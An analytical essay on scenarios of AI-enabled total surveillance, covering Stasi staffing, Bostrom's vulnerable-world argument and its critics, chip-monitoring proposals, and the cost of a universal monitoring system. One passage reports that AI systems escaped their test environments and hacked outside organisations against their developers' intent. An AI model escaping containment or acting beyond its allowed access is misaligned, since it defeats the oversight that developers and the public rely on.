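# Scenarios and Forecasts of AI-Enabled Total Surveillance

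## What total surveillance means, and what scenarios and forecasts claim

Total surveillance means watching nearly all people nearly all the time, and analysing and acting on what is observed. For most of its history, the idea appeared mainly in novels and prison designs. The secret police forces of the twentieth century wanted something like it but fell well short. Since the late 2000s, a small group of economists, philosophers and AI researchers, recently joined by the head of an AI company, have asked whether artificial intelligence could make it feasible. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the best-known scenario, in which everyone wears a camera and software interprets the feed around the clock.

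Two fears drive most writing about total surveillance. One is that some future technology will let any individual kill millions, so governments will have to watch everybody. The other is that a government able to watch everybody would never lose power. Writers tend to mix up whether a state could watch everyone, whether any state will, and whether watching people is enough to control them. A writer can answer one of these questions well without addressing the other two.

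### The chain and its four measures

Surveillance is easier to reason about as a chain of four steps: capture, storage, interpretation and response. In a bugged flat in East Germany, a hidden microphone captured the conversation and a recording stored it. Officers of the Stasi, the East German secret police, then turned the recording into a verbatim or summary report, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the Stasi's archive, and sent it to the unit that had ordered the bug. That unit decided what to do. The process could fail at any step. People who suspected a bug left a radio on or a tap running, which could make the recording impossible to evaluate even though the microphone had worked.

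Four measures describe how close a system is to total surveillance. Coverage is the share of people and places that its sensors reach, and continuity is the share of time that the sensors observe them. Interpretation is the share of the data that a person or a machine analyses, and response is how reliably someone acts on the result. Storage is not a separate measure, but it matters because it allows interpretation years after capture.

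The steps form a chain, so a system must succeed at all four to catch a given act. If it scores 90 percent on each measure and the gaps are independent of one another, it catches about 66 percent of acts (0.9 to the fourth power). At 99 percent on each, it catches about 96 percent. These figures are overestimates, because people with something to hide look for the gaps.

There is no agreed threshold for how close to 100 percent counts as "total", and there probably shouldn't be one, since it depends on the purpose of the surveillance. A ruler who wants to break up an opposition movement can succeed while missing a good deal. Bostrom's imagined government can miss almost nothing, because it has to stop every person who would destroy a city. The interpretation measure covers only how much is analysed, so software that analysed every second of footage would get the top score even if most of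 its analysis was wrong.

### A prison, a secret police and a city of cameras

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham conceived the panopticon in the eighteenth century, mainly as a prison. Its cells form a ring around a central inspection house, from which a single officer can look into any cell, though not all of them at once. The prisoners can't tell when he is looking, so they behave as though he always is.

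Bentham's panopticon hardly counts as surveillance on the four measures. Coverage is complete, but one officer watching two hundred cells can give each prisoner only about seven minutes of attention a day. Prisoners obey without being watched most of the time, but only if they believe the officer may be watching and fear punishment. So how much a system controls people doesn't depend only on how much it watches them. Bostrom borrowed Bentham's name for his "High-tech Panopticon", but in his version software examines every feed, because no threat of punishment would deter the people he worries about.

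East Germany is the usual example of a state that came close to total surveillance. The BStU, the German agency that kept the Stasi's records, says the Stasi had more than 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers by 1988, and that they made total surveillance of the whole society possible. The historian Gary Bruce, in a chapter of Uwe Spiekermann's collection *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), gives the same figure for staff but 173,000 informers, which makes about one in 50 East Germans aged 18 to 80. The informer counts differ because estimates have been revised. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported a new study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs that raised an earlier figure of 174,000 to 189,000.

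Another common ratio is one Stasi officer or informer for every 63 people, which New Histories (2011), a University of Sheffield magazine, calls conservative. It agrees with Bruce's ratio once children and the very old are included. The same article gives one Gestapo agent per 2,000 people and one KGB agent per 5,830, though those two figures appear to leave out informers. The Stasi had about one full-time staff member per 180 inhabitants.

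But most of these people were not watching anyone. Bruce studied Perleberg, a rural district of about 90,000 people. Its Stasi office had 53 full-time employees in 1989, of whom 24 worked directly on surveillance (elsewhere in the chapter he counts only 18 operational officers). The rest were mostly clerks and guards. The district also had about 624 informers, but if it followed the national pattern, more than a third of them were not informers in the usual sense. Some lent their homes for secret meetings, and others, typically local officials whose loyalties everyone knew, reported on the public mood in general terms.

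The paperwork gives an idea of how continuous the surveillance was. In a typical year of the mid-1980s, Perleberg's officers held about seven meetings with informers a day and received a little over 5,000 written reports. If each report had covered a different resident, the office would have needed about eighteen years to cover everyone in the district.

The reports were spread unevenly. Jens Gieseke, another contributor to Spiekermann's collection, argues that the Stasi put more pressure on some people than on others. Local offices concentrated on people trying to leave the country, who accounted for 70 to 80 percent of arrests after 1961, and on economic trouble, Western influence and the loyalty of the state's own elite. He quotes the historian Dorothee Wierling, who suggests that a considerable part of the population may never have felt touched by the Stasi. The BStU's phrase is therefore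 too strong under the definition of total surveillance given above. The Stasi had wide reach and could respond brutally, but for most people, most of the time, the continuity of its surveillance was close to zero.

Watching one person round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or the work of just over four people on forty-hour weeks. If every Stasi employee, including typists and kitchen staff, had done nothing but watch, they could have kept about 22,000 people in view, or one East German in 750. Informers partly got around this limit because they were already in the room and could interpret what they captured, passing on only what seemed to matter. But officers still had to recruit and meet each informer and read what they wrote.

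The ministry tried to solve this by hiring more people. Gieseke's volume of *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's handbook on the ministry, shows that the full-time staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, with 4,608 added in 1972 alone. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a cap. He cited the strained economy, cuts to planned funds and the small birth cohorts reaching working age, and he also worried that so large a staff was itself a security risk. Annual growth fell from around 4 percent to under 2, but didn't stop until 1987. Even so, the ministry is one of the clearest cases of a surveillance state running short of people.

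The Stasi was short of equipment as well as labour. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, recalled in an interview quoted by Reason, an American magazine, that his department could tap only forty telephones at a time. To add a target it had to drop one, which he blamed on a lack of equipment. Unlike labour, equipment gets cheaper, but even forty thousand lines would have been no use to Schmidt without the staff to listen to them.

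A city with ten thousand cameras and nobody watching the screens would score highly on coverage of its streets, though not its homes, and perfectly on continuity. The cameras would produce 240,000 hours of footage a day. Viewing it all at normal speed in eight-hour shifts would take 30,000 people, or fewer if each watched several screens with less attention to each. With nobody watching, interpretation is near zero, and there is no response until a crime sends a detective to the archive. Real camera networks now use software to varying degrees, but for decades they were roughly like this, because cheap sensors had removed the limit on capture but not the limit on interpretation.

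*The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) centres its argument about AI on this gap. It argues that governments and companies have long collected more data than they could make sense of, and that AI can now do the analysis. It takes a distinction from Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which infers what they intend. The cameras in the imaginary city do only the first. If this is right, the city can move much closer to total surveillance without buying more cameras, by using AI to analyse new recordings and anything it has already stored.

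Interpretation can also make up for missing coverage, because a state that can reliably infer a fact doesn't need a sensor to record it. Yank-Jacobs cites work from 2018 in which a model predicted age, gender, smoking status and heart trouble from images of the retina alone. AI of this kind doesn't remove the labour of response, so Bostrom's design keeps large offices of human staff to review what the software flags and to send out the police.

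### Four kinds of claim

Writers on total surveillance make claims of quite different sorts, and evidence that would sink one leaves another untouched.

In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. He knows that nobody can, so pointing this out is no objection. A critic has to show that his conclusions fail even in the imagined world, or that no technology we are likely to invent resembles the imagined one in the way that matters. Bostrom draws the general hypothesis that, at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless policing and global governance grow far stronger. The hypothesis carries no date, so another decade without catastrophe is only weak evidence against it. He calls it an open question but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

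Conditional warnings, the most common kind, have the form "if AI can do X, a state could do Y". *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects two. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI allowing "automated, detailed monitoring of everything that happens in public places" may make possible regimes far more stable than those of the past. Allan Dafoe, in a research agenda for AI governance, listed ubiquitous sensors and digital footprints among the things that could enable "robust totalitarianism". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued similarly in a 2026 essay quoted by Yank-Jacobs that a mass of data previously too large to sort through could now be "transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated" by AI.

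Critics can dispute such a warning by arguing that AI can't do X, or that even if it can, the state still couldn't do Y, because the data sit in places it can't reach, or people encrypt them, or officials refuse to act. Ord partly grants the second objection, since he mentions encrypted messages as a tool for rebellion and allows that the forces may stay in balance. As models have improved, the argument has shifted towards this second objection. The warning is about what a state could do, so the fact that no government has done it yet doesn't count against it. Readers who take these passages as predictions will judge them either too harshly or too generously.

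Some scenarios are meant as predictions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) narrate the arrival of superhuman AI in dated instalments and state that their goal "is predictive accuracy". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They also included numbers that others can check later, such as $35 billion of revenue in 2026 for a fictional leading company. A long story is nearly always wrong as a whole, because even ten independent steps that are each 80 percent likely will all come true only about one time in nine. It is fairer to score each step separately and check whether later steps depended on the ones that failed. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

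A forecast gives a date or a probability without telling a story. In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 percent. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, because most long-lasting tyrannies would still end some day, but gives no number. Forecasts are in principle the easiest claims to test, because you can wait and check, across many forecasts, whether events given a 5 percent chance happened about one time in twenty. Caplan's forecast is hard to test this way. Spread evenly over the thousand years, the risk is about 1 in 20,000 per year, so the years since 2008 provide almost no evidence either way, and nobody could ever observe that a regime was perpetual. For now, people can only challenge the forecast by challenging its premises.

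A single work often contains several kinds of claim. Bostrom's paper presents the thought experiment but also makes the conditional claim that if monitoring one person cost around $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The table lists each work under the kind of claim it relies on most.

| Author and year | Work | Kind of claim | Who does the watching | Date or probability |
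|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | *The Totalitarian Threat* | Forecast | A totalitarian world government, or totalitarian governments everywhere | 5% within 1,000 years |
| Dafoe, 2018 | *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* | Conditional warning | Elites and leaders, through sensors and digital footprints | None |
| Bostrom, 2019 | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | Thought experiment | AI classifiers, then human officers | None |
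| Ord, 2020 | *The Precipice* | Conditional warning | A regime with automated monitoring | "A credible chance", no number |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | *AI 2027* | Predictive scenario | Not its main subject, which is superhuman AI | 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI |
| Amodei, 2026 | Essay on the risks of AI | Conditional warning | A government using AI to read what it collects | None |

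## The vulnerable-world argument for watching everyone

Most people who write about total surveillance want to prevent it, but Bostrom asks whether we might have to accept it to survive our own inventions. He circulated the argument as a working paper in 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

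The "easy nukes" case illustrates a possible black ball. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Turning it into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes that glass, metal and a battery had been enough, and considers what governments could have done. They could have banned nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. They could have confiscated batteries and glass, but people would have hidden some first. After a few cities had been destroyed, he expects on-the-spot executions for possession, paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build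 a bomb.

### What makes a world vulnerable

The hypothesis concerns the world as it is now governed, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose (murders still happen even though every state forbids them). Second, no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Most pursue money, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

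Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing.

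He sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and surveillance helps with some far more than others.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | What watching citizens would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups with unusual motives | A chance to stop them before they act |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation | A few powerful states | Little, and it might make things worse |
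| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Usually little, since states can penalise polluters afterwards |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Careful people with bad luck | Nothing, since there is no attacker to find |

In a Type-1 case, the danger comes from people scattered through the population, and nobody knows in advance who they are. But monitoring the whole population would not remove a government's temptation to launch a first strike. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments strong enough to tax and conscript their people, so better domestic control could even add to the danger of war.

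A technology can qualify as Type-1 by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons; most cities would probably survive. But if they could make a pathogen in the same time that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

### The steps of the argument

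Bostrom doesn't set out his case for surveillance as a list, but it comes to this:

1. Some future technology may make mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. A few people would use it, and no punishment would deter them.
3. Giving up technology, changing people's motives, restricting materials and threatening punishment will not work against every such technology.
4. That leaves intercepting attackers with near-perfect reliability, which means watching everyone.
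5. The capacity to do so must exist beforehand, because the warning might be only hours or days.

### Could mass destruction become cheap?

In a November 2018 reply to the working paper *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable. People in technology were warning that individuals could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes and hacking, but Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons are level with the AK-47 per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.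 Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

A trend could stay flat right up to the day somebody drew a black ball. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that people rarely discover dangerous new weapons by chance. They discover them by understanding nature well enough to know where to search, so a long quiet period is little evidence of what better understanding will turn up. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who was experienced with weapons and had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

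Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium is hot enough to split carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could set the sands alight. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a single discovery could destroy a civilization even if nothing in its history suggested the danger.

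I think Hanson's evidence refutes the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable, but not the vulnerable-world hypothesis itself. Nielsen's examples don't show that the hypothesis is likely, and he acknowledges that nobody can test it in the usual way. Hanson's other worry, that "bad cases make bad law", therefore has some merit. Anyone who cites an unlikely catastrophe as a reason for stronger government must also count the risk of an unlikely tyranny against it, and nobody has good estimates for either.

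Events in 2026 gave the premise some support it lacked in 2018. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable over concerns that people could use it for hacking and terrorism. Officials lifted the ban after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. The company voluntarily withheld another model, Mythos, from the public. In July, according to the host of a Lawfare podcast (August 2026), AI systems escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which their developers had not intended.

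This suggests that machines are starting to provide a skill that used to take years to acquire, but it is much weaker evidence of how destructive that skill could be. A ban shows only what officials feared, and hacking has so far caused nothing close to the harm in Bostrom's definition. Biology is more worrying because a pathogen can spread by itself, but an attacker also needs materials and has to make the laboratory work succeed. Advice from a model removes only part of the difficulty, and how much depends on whether a lack of knowledge or the practical work was holding people back.

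For now, the companies that run the strongest models can refuse dangerous requests. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander expected these to match Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months of his writing, and said nobody knew what would happen then.

### Would anybody use it?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or wanting to see what would happen. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

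Critics answer that this lumps together very different people. Governments can sometimes bargain with a group that threatens destruction to get something else. People who want destruction for its own sake are fewer, and perhaps too isolated or incompetent to manage it. Their incompetence is reassuring if mass destruction is hard to carry out. It would hardly matter if nuclear weapons were easy to make, and if one release could kill billions, a single competent person would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

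A different objection is that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. Milan Ćirković makes this objection in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, naming the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites an alien civilization to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. Heavier policing would then produce more would-be destroyers, which would seem to justify even heavier policing. He would rather shrink the residual by resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people.

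Bostrom had already argued that shrinking the apocalyptic residual would achieve surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many attackers a black-ball technology would require. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each step up in scale as roughly equally likely. From a million to eight billion is about 3.9 factors of ten. A halving is 0.3 of a factor of ten, so halving the residual would change the outcome in about 8 percent of that range. Bostrom himself estimates that it would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

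The same arithmetic weakens Ćirković's warning, because doubling the residual would add only about as much risk as halving it removes. Surveillance would have to increase the number of such people many times over before the effect dominated. A novel can't be evidence of whether it would, but the mechanism is plausible enough to deserve study.

### The other ways out

Stopping technological progress altogether would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and a catastrophe in its own right. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but if the dangerous ones arrive eventually, this only delays the problem.

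Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too early on avoiding dangerous technologies. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic can still find a fault because he knows roughly what each group of parts does. Ćirković argues that researchers could map possible technologies in the same way, identify the "black balls" and avoid developing them. He admits that the map would be enormously complex, but puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible.

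Another problem is that a good map would show an attacker where to look. Nielsen tells the story of Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer who described the ingredients of a crude bomb in an interview but held back some details. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design. The difficulty of getting plutonium protected everyone else.

Controlling materials has worked well for nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and Bostrom knows of no non-state group that has ever had them. Controlling materials can't work where the ingredients are already in every house. Deterrence fails because some attackers would accept certain capture or death.

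Defence poses the biggest problem for Bostrom's argument. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems might blunt an engineered pandemic without surveillance. Bostrom acknowledges that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, but he says little about defence when he compares ways of stabilising the world. His defenders reply that a technology we could protect ourselves against wouldn't be a black ball. This protects the argument by definition but makes its first premise harder to establish, because someone now has to show that defences would fail as well as that a weapon could be cheap and terrible.

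Some critics go further and want all technology to advance faster, so that defences arrive sooner. But after a defence such as a vaccine is invented, it may still have to reach billions of people, and an attacker needs to succeed only once, anywhere, before it does.

### How reliable interception would have to be

If there were 8,000 would-be attackers, each able to destroy one city, and civilization could survive the loss of ten cities, the police would have to stop about 99.9 percent of the attackers. If failures in coverage, continuity, interpretation and response are independent, each of the four would have to work about 99.97 percent of the time. If a single attacker could kill billions, a 99.9 percent success rate would be far too low. For a 90 percent chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could miss only about one attacker in 76,000.

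The surveillance would also have to work in every country. Bostrom writes that for such a pathogen it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to put it in place. He compares a state that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore pairs preventive policing with strong global governance, although he allows that one dominant superpower could impose the arrangement in an emergency.

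Universal monitoring might still not be enough. A member of the apocalyptic residual could get a job inside the system, and a government might use its new powers to cause a catastrophe of its own. Bostrom accepts that feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent activity. He claims only that a state making full use of existing technology could handle a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

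### Why not wait for a warning?

Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger to appear could leave too little time to respond. In his example, a laboratory publishes a paper and, a week later, a blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. The authorities might have hours or days to act, while a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build. He also doubts that danger reliably produces action. Both superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

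Bostrom suggests that states could build the surveillance capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. But a system that can start within hours needs its sensors in place. Everyone would have to own the device, or live among cameras that somebody could switch on. Only a rule would prevent full surveillance, and a later government could change that rule. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, but replies that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a panicked government from building a worse one.

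The blogger example raises another problem. Software can't flag preparations that nobody has described to it, so someone would have to work out what the new attack looks like and update the whole system before the first reader tried it. Building the system in advance shortens this delay but doesn't remove it.

### What Bostrom concludes, and how people misread him

Bostrom concludes that these considerations give a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not judge the overall balance. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people blandly conventional, though he says almost nothing more about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. Hanson objects to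 that omission, arguing that if Bostrom is looking for new advantages of stronger government, somebody should also be looking for new disadvantages.

In his paper, Bostrom neither presents the High-tech Panopticon as a plan he wants to carry out nor claims that even a slight belief in the hypothesis requires watching everyone on Earth, though critics often say he does. Ćirković finds a similar misunderstanding in a 2023 article by Hobson and Corry, and points out that the measures Bostrom discusses become more drastic only as the threat grows.

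Bostrom is partly to blame. In a box of policy implications on the first page, he writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". It is easy to miss the word "general", by which he means protection against any dangerous technology that might be invented. He thinks narrower measures can protect against particular dangers.

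Sympathetic readers can make the opposite mistake. Nielsen describes universal surveillance as best considered when the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. This omits the argument that an imminent threat may leave no time to build a surveillance system.

### Watching laboratories and chips instead

Bostrom suggests that in practice it might be prudent to start with partial measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biological laboratories and monitor what they do there. They could track key materials and require suppliers to know their customers. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

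These measures suit the early years of a dangerous technology, when using it still takes specialised equipment and rare skills. Laboratory workers give up some privacy as a condition of the job, while everyone else keeps theirs. But bad actors can seek out countries with laxer rules, and controls on samples don't stop information from spreading. Bostrom expects such measures to protect against only some scenarios, perhaps temporarily. Because the first premise is so uncertain, it seems to me better to carry out these measures properly before considering anything larger.

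The most detailed plan of this narrower kind is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It presents its recommended course, called Plan A, as a story. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040.

Because neither government trusts the other, each needs to see what the other is doing. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), also by Alexander, explains the method. A handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. They can find most existing chips through sales records and by spotting large data centres. The planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Under the plan, the governments would move these chips to sites that both audit.

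Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that there would be two kinds of data centre. Those that train new models would publish all their activity so that anyone could check it. Those that answer customers' questions would have slow connections between chips, which would make training on them extremely inefficient. Customers' use would stay as private as it is now. By the measures used for total surveillance, the plan would cover nearly all advanced chips but barely change coverage of people outside the industry.

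Several critics nevertheless called the plan a "global panopticon". Alexander, who wrote some of its text, compares it to the American rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He guesses that chip-making, now about as regulated as the average industry, would become more regulated than 95 percent of industries. He concedes that the plan has drawbacks, including a ban on training new open-weight models and possibly a temporary tax on consumer hardware. He also worries that a less idealistic government might keep the ban but drop the requirement to share research, which is meant to spread power.

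That last worry seems to me more serious than the panopticon charge. Another critic, Séb Krier, objected that a small elite would decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban the most dangerous research, but denies that this creates a global central planner.

Plan A would even end some monitoring that happens today. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. Alexander quotes a report that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. The company decided not to. Plan A calls for providers to keep no data from consumer use, so there would be no such records to review. That could make it harder to stop terrorists with bioweapons, one of the problems Kokotajlo wants to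 solve, because a record of someone's questions might be an early sign of an attack. Models could still refuse dangerous requests.

Plan A can avoid surveilling ordinary people because it mainly addresses a race between a few powerful actors. Bostrom classes a reckless race to superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability, which watching citizens does little to prevent. Misuse by individuals becomes a concern later, when AI has made biology much more powerful. *Introducing Plan A* proposes confining AI-assisted growth to heavily monitored economic zones, partly to stop anyone from turning a technology for curing cancer into a weapon.

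This works only while dangerous AI needs enormous data centres. Chips and algorithms improve every year, and training that takes a city-sized site today may eventually run on a university department's hardware. Anyone could then hide a few scattered supercomputers, which would move the problem from Type-2a towards Type-1. Alexander says that such agreements would then become impossible, and that stopping improvements in chips and algorithms entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". The planners propose to finish the work within a couple of decades, before the hardware gets that cheap.

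## The design, cost and false alarms of the High-tech Panopticon

Plan A can avoid watching ordinary people because inspectors can count chips. If a weapon needed nothing that anyone could count, Bostrom thinks states would have to watch people instead, and his High-tech Panopticon illustrates how they might do this. The description is one long paragraph of his paper, plus some endnotes, and he says the details are only for illustration. But the cost and the risk of abuse depend on such details.

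### How the system would work

In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a device. He presents it as a slightly more advanced version of offenders' ankle tags, police body cameras and mobile phones.

The tag encrypts its video and sound and uploads them continuously. Even at one megabit per second, enough for a single video stream of modest quality, each person would produce about 11 gigabytes a day, and humanity nearly 90 billion gigabytes. Software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. Encrypting messages wouldn't keep them private, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

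When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", one of several vast office complexes staffed around the clock. There a "freedom officer" watches on several screens and listens through headphones. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. Arrests and other penalties are reserved for the few wearers who refuse to stop after repeated warnings. This gradual approach would work well enough for somebody who had bought an odd mixture of chemicals for an innocent reason, but warning a wearer who was about to release a pathogen would be a mistake, because it would prompt them to release it sooner.

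People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them adequately. Bostrom expects this to include most indoor spaces and vehicles, so somebody would have to install cameras in most of the world's homes. A flat battery or a scarf over the lens would also look much like deliberate evasion. If each tag's feed went blank once every thousand days, the authorities would have to explain about eight million cases a day.

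To protect privacy, the design uses software that blurs intimate body parts and can remove faces and name tags, releasing them only when an investigation needs them. Human supervisors and other software monitor the officers for abuse. If the classifier analyses only the blurred video, a plotter can hide things in the blurred areas, but if it analyses the original, an unblurred recording exists that someone could steal or misuse. Removing faces also does little to anonymise a feed that shows the wearer's home, workplace and family.

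In his notes, Bostrom suggests that mixed-reality glasses, which overlay images on what the wearer sees, could replace the necklace and might be useful enough that people would want them. He also suggests that the public could do some of the monitoring. The system would send an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of those citizens voted to investigate.

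A vote like this would restrain the officers, but it adds another way for the system to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the citizens vote independently and each has a 5 percent chance of suspecting an innocent wearer. About 3 percent of harmless feeds would then go forward. If a real plot were so subtle that each citizen had only a 20 percent chance of recognising it, the vote would miss about one plotter in 430. A system that had to stop 99.9 percent of plotters could miss only one in a thousand from all kinds of failure combined.

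### Whether $140 a year is affordable

Bostrom says that $140 per person a year would come to less than 1 percent of world output. He doesn't estimate what the system would cost, break down the $140 or say how he measures output. Economists can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which accounts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries.

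The table takes world output from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Its population figures are the UN's figure of about 7.7 billion for 2019 and the 8.2 billion projected for July 2026 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

| Year and measure | Cost at $140 each | World output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market rates | $1.08 trillion | $88.5 trillion | 1.22% |
| 2019, purchasing power | $1.08 trillion | $140.6 trillion | 0.77% |
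| 2026, market rates | $1.15 trillion | $126.3 trillion | 0.91% |
| 2026, purchasing power | $1.15 trillion | $222.8 trillion | 0.52% |

When Bostrom published the paper, his claim was correct at purchasing power parity but slightly wrong at market rates. An earlier World Bank estimate put 2019 output at $133 trillion by purchasing power, which gives 0.81 percent, so the claim still holds on that measure. By 2026 it holds on both measures. The UN's higher projection of 8.3 billion people, reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), barely changes the result.

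Part of the improvement comes from inflation. By the IMF's figures, world output at market exchange rates grows by about 43 percent in dollars between 2019 and 2026, but only about 19 percent in real terms. If the cost of monitoring had risen with prices, $140 would have become roughly $167, and the total would still be about 1.1 percent of output. Market rates are probably the fairer measure for most of the system, because chips and cloud computing cost much the same everywhere, though officers' wages vary with local incomes.

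Who pays for the system matters much more to Bostrom's argument than whether the true share is 0.9 or 1.2 percent. A country with an output of $1,000 per head would have to spend 14 percent of that output on the system. The argument depends on every country taking part, so rich countries would have to pay for poor ones.

Some reports mistook Bostrom's annual cost of $140 per person, or 38 cents a day, for the price of a tag. In April 2019 the journalist Mike Brown wrote in *How to Protect Humanity From the Invention That Inadvertently Kills Us All* that the total would cover everyone "if every tag cost $140". Four days later BillK (2019), in *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, copied the mistake to a mailing list. Bostrom's figure covers the device, data transmission, storage, computing and staff for one year. A $140 tag that lasted four years would cost only $35 a year.

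Bostrom expects falling prices and better AI to make the system affordable, but he doesn't show that they will lower the cost to $140. *How vulnerable is the world?*, his later essay with van der Merwe, leaves the figure out and says only that the system could soon become technically feasible.

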